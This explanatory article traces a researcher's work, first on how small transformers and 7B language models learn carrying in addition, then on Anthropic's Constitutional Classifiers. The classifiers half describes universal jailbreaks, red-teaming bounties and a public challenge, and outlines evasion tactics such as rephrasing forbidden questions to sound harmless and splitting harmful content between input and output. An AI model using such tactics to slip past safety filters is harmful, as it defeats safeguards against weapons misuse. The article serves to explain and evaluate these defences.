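The MLP's neurons are the entries of $\max(0, W_1 x_i)$, and there are 128 of them in Kruthoff's main models. An MLP can change the digit at a position but cannot bring in a digit from another position, so any step that combines two positions needs attention.

To find out what a part of the network contributes, researchers switch it off and see which abilities disappear, a method called ablation. This gives stronger evidence than reading the numbers inside the network, since a part may hold information that the rest of the network never uses.

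### Carrying in four steps

Write $s_i$ for the sum of the two digits in column $i$, counting from the right, and $c_i$ for the one (or zero) carried into that column. The schoolbook method gives the answer digit $r_i$ and the next carry as

$$r_i = (s_i + c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_i + c_i \ge 10, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Kruthoff took every pair of non-negative whole numbers with a sum below 1,000, which gives $1 + 2 + \dots + 1000 = 500{,}500$ pairs. In his main setting, he trained on 30% of them and tested on the rest. He built models with one, two and three layers and did six training runs for each setting. Most of the models are encoder-only, which means every position can take information from every other and the model produces all three answer digits at once.

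The two-layer models learned to add perfectly. For 357 + 218 they go through these steps:

1. Attention in the first layer brings together the two digits of each column. On a grid of the weights $A_{ij}$ this shows up as a staircase.
2. By the end of the first layer, the network has separated columns that reach 10 from columns that do not. Here $3 + 2$ and $5 + 1$ stay below 10, while $7 + 8$ reaches 15.
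3. In the second layer, one attention head brings in the result from the column to the right. Kruthoff calls it a decision head, because it settles which columns need a carried one. In this sum only the tens do.
4. The final MLP adds the one. The 6 in the tens column becomes a 7, and the answer is 575.

To see the second and third steps, Kruthoff plotted the internal lists for 20,000 sums along the directions in which they vary most. The sums group by whether a column reaches 10 after the first layer, and by whether the column needs a carried one after the second layer's attention.

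The ablations are more convincing. With the final MLP switched off, the network typically answers 357 + 218 with 565 instead of 575. On sums like this, where only the units produce a carry, the accuracy of the tens digit drops to 0.10. Adding one to the tens digit makes a further 0.90 of the answers right, so practically every error is a missing carry. With the decision head switched off, the network still carries where it should, but it also adds a one to some sums that do not need it. Deciding whether to carry and adding the carry therefore depend on different parts of the network.

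Kruthoff then found about 86 neurons, two thirds of the final MLP layer, whose removal stops the model from carrying but leaves sums that don't require carrying correct. In models with wider MLPs he found about 282 of 512 neurons and about 650 of 1,024, again more than half of the layer. The same pattern appeared in other designs, including decoder-only models, which write the answer one digit at a time from the left, as language models do.

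| Model | Part switched off | Tens digit right, no carry needed | Tens digit right, carry from the units | Tens digit too low by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, decoder-only | Whole final MLP | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Two layers, decoder-only | About 92 neurons | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Two layers, 512-neuron MLP | About 282 neurons | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Three layers | Whole final MLP | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

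The clearest example is a two-layer model trained on four-digit sums. Without its final MLP, the model is wrong on every digit that needs a carried one, and adding one to each of those digits corrects them all.

The steps were less clearly separated in some models. One two-layer model, trained on only 10% of the sums, passed the carry information along in the first layer. In the three-layer models, switching off any single head in the last two layers had little effect, and Kruthoff thinks several heads jointly determine whether to carry a one.

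### One layer and longer sums

The one-layer models never learned to add perfectly. They sort sums by whether a column reaches 10, but not by whether it needs a carried one. In each run of the main setting, the part of attention that determines the weights $A_{ij}$ changes suddenly during training. This differs from "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later does well on new ones. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports abrupt learning in other small transformers that add numbers of up to four digits. The partial solution there is the leading digit of the answer, which is the carry out of the last column.

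Kruthoff also tested whether a model trained on three-digit sums could add six-digit numbers. Accuracy was only 10 to 15%. One model got about 20% right halfway through training but 2% at the end. By the halfway point, its attention had formed a staircase pattern across all six columns, but further training on three-digit sums partly destroyed this pattern.

Adding only 100 six-digit sums to the 150,150 training examples prevented this, raising six-digit accuracy to 0.93. In another experiment, Kruthoff took the model from halfway through training and trained it briefly on 500 six-digit sums. It then scored 0.94 on six digits and 0.97 on three, while the overall size of its weights changed by only 0.2%. He suspects that the extra examples let the network extend the mechanism it had already learned for three digits.

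He concludes that the model with 100 added examples still implements the carrying algorithm. The attention patterns support this, but the final MLP no longer has the same role. Switching it off makes the model worse at nearly all sums except those that need a carry in the three new columns, nearly the opposite of what happens in the three-digit models. Adding examples worked much less well in decoder-only models. Even 500 brought six-digit accuracy to only 0.59 and made three-digit addition worse.

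### The same task in other small models

Three months before Kruthoff's preprint, Quirke and Barez (2023) analysed a small transformer that adds in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*. They presented the paper at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, but Kruthoff's reference list does not include it. Their one-layer model mostly adds five-digit numbers and writes the answer from left to right. For each answer digit, three attention heads attend to three neighbouring columns, and the MLP combines their outputs. One layer can therefore carry, although Kruthoff's one-layer models did not learn to. Quirke and Barez suggested that the MLP stores a table of 60 combinations, but they did not test this. Kruthoff's ablations gave direct evidence about what the MLP does, though in a different model.

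The one-layer model fails when a carry runs through several columns. In 445 + 555, the carry from the units raises the tens from 9 to 10, and the carry from the tens raises the hundreds from 9 to 10. Kruthoff's three-digit data hardly tests this, because every sum is below 1,000 and so a carry can pass through at most one column that would otherwise add up to 9, as in 357 + 248 = 605.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, solved the problem with two or three layers and extra training on long chains of carries. They describe a method that works from left to right and gives each column one of three labels: 1 if it must produce a carry, 0 if it cannot, and U (uncertain) if its digits sum to 9. An uncertain column takes the value of the column to its right. In 555 + 448, the labels are U, U and 1, which resolve to 1, 1 and 1, and the answer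 is 1003. Kruthoff's models had also begun to treat 9 as a special case.

In the July 2026 version, Quirke and colleagues report on 46 models, of which 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions. They found the same basic circuit in all 27 of the accurate models that can add. In four models they studied more closely, they could also change just the deciding carry, and only the answer digit that should change did. This test is stricter than Kruthoff's because the network has to continue correctly with a different carry, whereas removing the ability to carry only shows where the network needs it.

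### From small models to language models

Kruthoff tested his findings on three language models with seven billion parameters each: Alpaca, which he trained himself from published code; Llemma, which specialises in mathematics; and Zephyr. He gave each model 1,000 sums of two four-digit numbers. All three had many attention heads with at least part of a staircase, and switching off just two of these heads caused a large drop in accuracy.

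| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy without two key heads |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Llemma 7B | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.85 | 0.34 or 0.35, depending on the pair |

Internally, Llemma first groups sums by whether a column reaches 10 and later by whether it needs a carried one, as the small models do. Carrying errors made up 64% of Llemma's mistakes and 74% of Zephyr's. Kruthoff fairly calls all this "suggestive evidence". The ablations show that the two heads matter for addition, but not that they do the carrying, and he did not isolate neurons that add the one.

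Later work suggests that larger models add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that the open language model GPT-J represents numbers as points on a helix and adds by manipulating those points. Rotation makes a separate carry unnecessary. On a dial marked from 0 to 99, turning 57 steps and then 18 more ends at 75, even though the units digits, 7 and 8, add up to 15. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a similar result by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B uses one addition mechanism for several kinds of task, including those with months and weekdays. The mechanism consists of circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps.

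One of Kruthoff's small models contained a circle of this kind. The model arranged the digits in a pentagon, with 0 and 5 at one corner, 1 and 6 at the next, and so on. When the sum needed a carried one, the pentagon turned by one corner. So a network can follow the carrying algorithm and still use rotation for one of its steps.

In 2025 Anthropic, the company Kruthoff later joined, studied its own model Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Quirke and colleagues, Jack Lindsey and others found in that study that the model adds by combining lookup tables with an estimate of the size of the answer. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that the algorithm in their own small models carries over to large ones.

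Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, cites Kruthoff's paper as evidence that 7B LLaMA models add columns and propagate carries in separate layers, which is a stronger claim than Kruthoff made. Yan studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which correctly answered 97% of sums with one to six digits. He trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a given fact from a network's internal numbers. By layer 19 of 32, they could read almost perfectly whether each column produced a carry, but they could also read the complete sum, so the result does not establish that the model works out the carries first. Because the digits of a sum determine its carries, a probe might find them even in a model that adds by rotation.

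Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested whether a model uses such information. He studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers also released versions from earlier stages of training. Probes could read the carries in this model too. Dalton then took pairs of sums with opposite carries into one column and replaced internal numbers from one sum with those from the other, which should have changed a single digit of the answer. Copying the numbers directly never produced the expected answer in 64 trials. A method that learns which part of the internal numbers to swap succeeded in 12.5% of cases for the fully trained model and 1.6% for an early version. Dalton cautions that the failure does not show that the model adds without carrying, because the carry may be spread across the network or he may have intervened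 in the wrong places.

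## Anthropic and Constitutional Classifiers, from 2024 or 2025

Kruthoff joined Anthropic between February 2024, when he still used his Princeton address, and 31 January 2025, when the company's Constitutional Classifiers paper appeared with his name on it. He had probably left Princeton by September 2024, because the Institute for Advanced Study does not list him in its 2024–2025 member directory. No known public source gives his starting date. The paper describes a two-month test of a prototype, so people were training that prototype in 2024, but it does not specify who trained which version.

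*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) has seven equal first authors: Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong, Jesse Mu, Jerry Wei, Kruthoff, Scott Goodfriend and Euan Ong. Kruthoff was one of six people who led classifier training and one of five who led classifier experiments and analysis. Only Wei and Alwin Peng also led both, which makes them his closest documented collaborators. Mu, Hoagy Cunningham and Eric Christiansen also led training, and Tong and Sharma also led experiments. Kruthoff does not appear in the contributions statement under synthetic data, evaluations, red teaming or writing. The statement does not break down the training work further, so there is no basis for crediting him alone with any of the design choices described below.

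### Why universal jailbreaks matter

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. Sharma and colleagues were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, strategies that get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a harmful domain. A jailbreak that works on only one question would be of little use to someone without scientific training who wanted to make a chemical or biological weapon, because they would need detailed answers to many questions and could not tell which answers were wrong.

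They illustrate this with a process of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. Suppose that an unguarded model gives a novice a 95% chance of completing each step. The chance of finishing is then $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. For a guarded model, they assume that the attacker gets full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise, and that half the detail gives a 50% chance of completing the step. Each step now succeeds with probability

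$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77,$$

and $0.77^{50}$ is about 0.0002%. The chance of finishing has fallen by a factor of roughly 36,000, which the paper rounds up to five orders of magnitude. Real novices could ask again after a failed step, however, and Sharma and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration.

### From written rules to training data

Constitutional Classifiers are language models that filter another model's inputs and outputs, with a separate classifier for each. Both learn from examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post about the paper, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

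The published constitution for chemical weapons has a short list of forbidden topics and a much longer list of permitted ones. The permitted list includes school chemistry, gardening advice, making a fake ID and counterfeiting money. The last two are harmful but unrelated to chemical weapons, so the classifiers must learn not to flag them. Training on examples from the permitted list improved robustness by more than 40%. A classifier that reliably recognises harmless text can use a stricter threshold without blocking more ordinary users.

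The team produced the examples with a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It wrote questions on every topic in the constitution, followed by harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed accidental refusals, which would have interfered with training the classifiers. The team then translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the same question appeared in many forms with the same label. They also added ordinary questions and answers from contractors. If a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new data without collecting examples by hand.

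For the prototype, they also used automated red teaming, in which a language model generated attacks to find the system's weaknesses. They left the resulting data out of the later classifiers because its supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the forbidden content.

### Scoring text after every token

The input classifier receives the user's whole message inside instructions that end with the unfinished sentence "The dialog was". It predicts whether the next words are "harmful" or "not harmful". This makes classification resemble the task language models learn first, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word).

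The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete text will be harmful. If this estimate exceeds a threshold, the answer stops.

Each training text has only one label, $y$, which is 1 if the text as a whole is harmful and 0 if it is not. There are no labels for individual tokens. If $p_t$ is the prediction after token $t$, the training loss is

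$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\rm NTP} - \sum_t \Big[\, y\log p_t + (1-y)\log(1-p_t) \Big].$$

Training adjusts the classifier to make this number small. The sum penalises every prediction that differs from the label, and it penalises confident mistakes the most. Training therefore pushes the classifier towards a high score even on the first few words of a harmful text. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\rm NTP}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token. It limits overfitting, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

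The simplest choice for $p_t$ is the current score, $s_t$. In use, however, the system cannot take back a decision to stop, so what matters is the highest score so far. Training moves gradually from one to the other:

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,s_t + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} s_\tau.$$

The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and rises steadily until it reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training.

Suppose that the scores for four tokens are 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4, and that the threshold is 0.7. The output stops at the third token, and the lower score at the fourth comes too late to change that. Early in training, the fourth prediction is simply 0.4. Halfway through the shift, it is $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.6$, and at the end it is 0.8. The total penalty for the four predictions, leaving out the next-token term, changes as follows:

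| Stage of the shift | Fourth prediction | Penalty if the text is harmless | Penalty if the text is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start ($\omega = 0$) | 0.4 | 2.58 | 4.65 |
| Halfway ($\omega = 0.5$) | 0.6 | 2.99 | 4.24 |
| End ($\omega = 1$) | 0.8 | 3.68 | 3.95 |

If the text is harmless, the 0.8 was a false alarm, and by the end of the shift the classifier is penalized for it again at every later token. If the text is harmful, one confident detection is enough, and the classifier is not penalized if its score drops later. Both changes match how the filter works in practice. Using the highest score from the start would make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would receive a correction, whereas using the current score corrects every token separately.

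Sharma and colleagues chose to score every output token because it made streaming simpler, even though the method used for the input classifier also performed slightly better on outputs. To check whether the filter stops answers soon enough, they tested the system on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, and it blocked 96.7% of them. In 117 cases, the part a user would have seen before the block was already harmful, according to a language model that compared it with an unguarded answer.

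In other experiments, classifiers worked best when they started from a model trained only to predict text. A model with safety training has already learned a standard of harm that conflicts with the constitution's narrower rules. It may, for instance, treat every discussion of explosives as forbidden. Larger classifiers and more training data also helped.

### The prototype and the later version

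The paper's two main results come from different systems. Human red teamers attacked a prototype that refused far too many requests, while the usable version was tested only by automated methods.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
| Forbidden content | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
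| Main test | Human red teaming, over 3,000 estimated hours | Automated jailbreak attempts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak found | Jailbreak success cut from 86% to under 5% |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Extra computing cost | High, no figure given | 23.7% |

For the prototype test, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws. About 183 actively participated. They received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all of them. A language model graded each answer against a list of details that an unguarded model typically provides, and an answer with at least half the usual score counted as a success. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. One had seemed to because an error let users see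 up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

Willison (2025) was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a concerning gap. The paper does report partial successes, with nine reports answering more than six questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. At full detail, the best participant answered six questions across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues argue that many answers scored higher than their usefulness warranted, because participants had made the questions sound harmless or obtained answers so long that they matched the grading list. That is plausible, but it also means the grading was unreliable, which makes the failure to find a universal jailbreak harder to interpret.

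The refusal rate is a bigger problem, because a filter that blocks nearly half of all conversations can stop jailbreaks much more easily than one people would want to use. The later version mostly solved this, but the evidence for it is weaker because nobody tried to break it by hand for the paper. The team also kept only automated attacks that worked on a helpful-only model, so the 86% success rate without classifiers isn't the rate for jailbreak attempts in general.

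The classifiers added about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. They affected chemistry questions more, blocking an additional 3.4% in a set from real users and wrongly flagging 26% on a graduate-level test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their red teamers represented only some of the people who might attack such a system. Participants could be paid for answers with half the usual detail, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks. The grading could not always distinguish general knowledge from instructions that someone could act on, and the tests covered only a chatbot with a fixed set of questions. The researchers expected further testing to reveal new weaknesses and recommended using the classifiers alongside other defences.

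### The public challenge and use in Anthropic's products

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

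Anthropic counted 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of work. The 339 appear to be those who passed the first question, so more people may have tried. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four successful participants needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would not have known. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have fixed weaknesses as people found them.

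In May 2025, Anthropic made Constitutional Classifiers part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are for models that might significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers block content in real time. Anthropic supplements them with slower, more powerful monitoring systems, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and procedures for retraining the classifiers quickly. Vetted users with a legitimate need can get access without the filters.

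The deployed classifiers were smaller than the ones in the public challenge and aimed for fewer false alarms, so Anthropic warned that they might be less robust. A version prepared for release blocked 98.3% of the attacks that had succeeded in the earlier bug-bounty programme, compared with 93.1% for the older system. Those attacks were already known, so the result doesn't show how the new version would do against people adapting to it. Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

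### Constitutional Classifiers++

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They found that because one of the original classifiers saw only the input and the other only the output, attackers could split or disguise harmful content so that neither part looked suspicious alone. The new system includes a classifier that reads each answer together with the question.

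This was more robust but took about 50% more compute to run than the previous system. To reduce that, Cunningham and colleagues added a first check that uses little compute, a probe that looks for signs of harmful content in numbers the guarded model already computes. Only conversations it flags go on to a second check, which uses more compute and combines another probe with a separate classifier.

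They also changed how training treats individual tokens. The 2025 loss penalises a low score on the first words of a harmful text even if those words are harmless. The loss for the new probes concentrates on the tokens that matter most, so a probe can score the opening as harmless until the context changes. They also average scores over several neighbouring tokens, which prevents a single false spike from getting the whole text flagged.

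According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the complete system adds about 1% to the compute used and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but that older figure was too uncertain for such a precise comparison. Red teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the new system without finding a universal jailbreak. An intermediate version, without the probes, had also withstood the paid red teamers, but experts outside the programme then broke it with considerable effort and automated tools. Failing to find a universal jailbreak in one red-teaming programme is therefore limited evidence that none exists.

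### Kruthoff's role since January 2025

Kruthoff is not an author of the 2026 paper, which Cunningham and colleagues presented at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. Anthropic's 2025 announcement of the Safeguards Research Team also leaves him out of its list of members, although the classifiers paper gives that team as its authors' affiliation. Neither omission shows that he left the company. The list also omits Cunningham, who was later joint first author of the 2026 paper, all of whose authors were at Anthropic. Mu and Christiansen, who led classifier training with Kruthoff in 2025, are not authors of the 2026 paper either.

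His current role is not publicly known. His profile at the Institute for Advanced Study lists no later employer. The January 2025 paper is his only known publication from Anthropic, and he has no known interviews, talks or posts about his move there or his views on AI safety.
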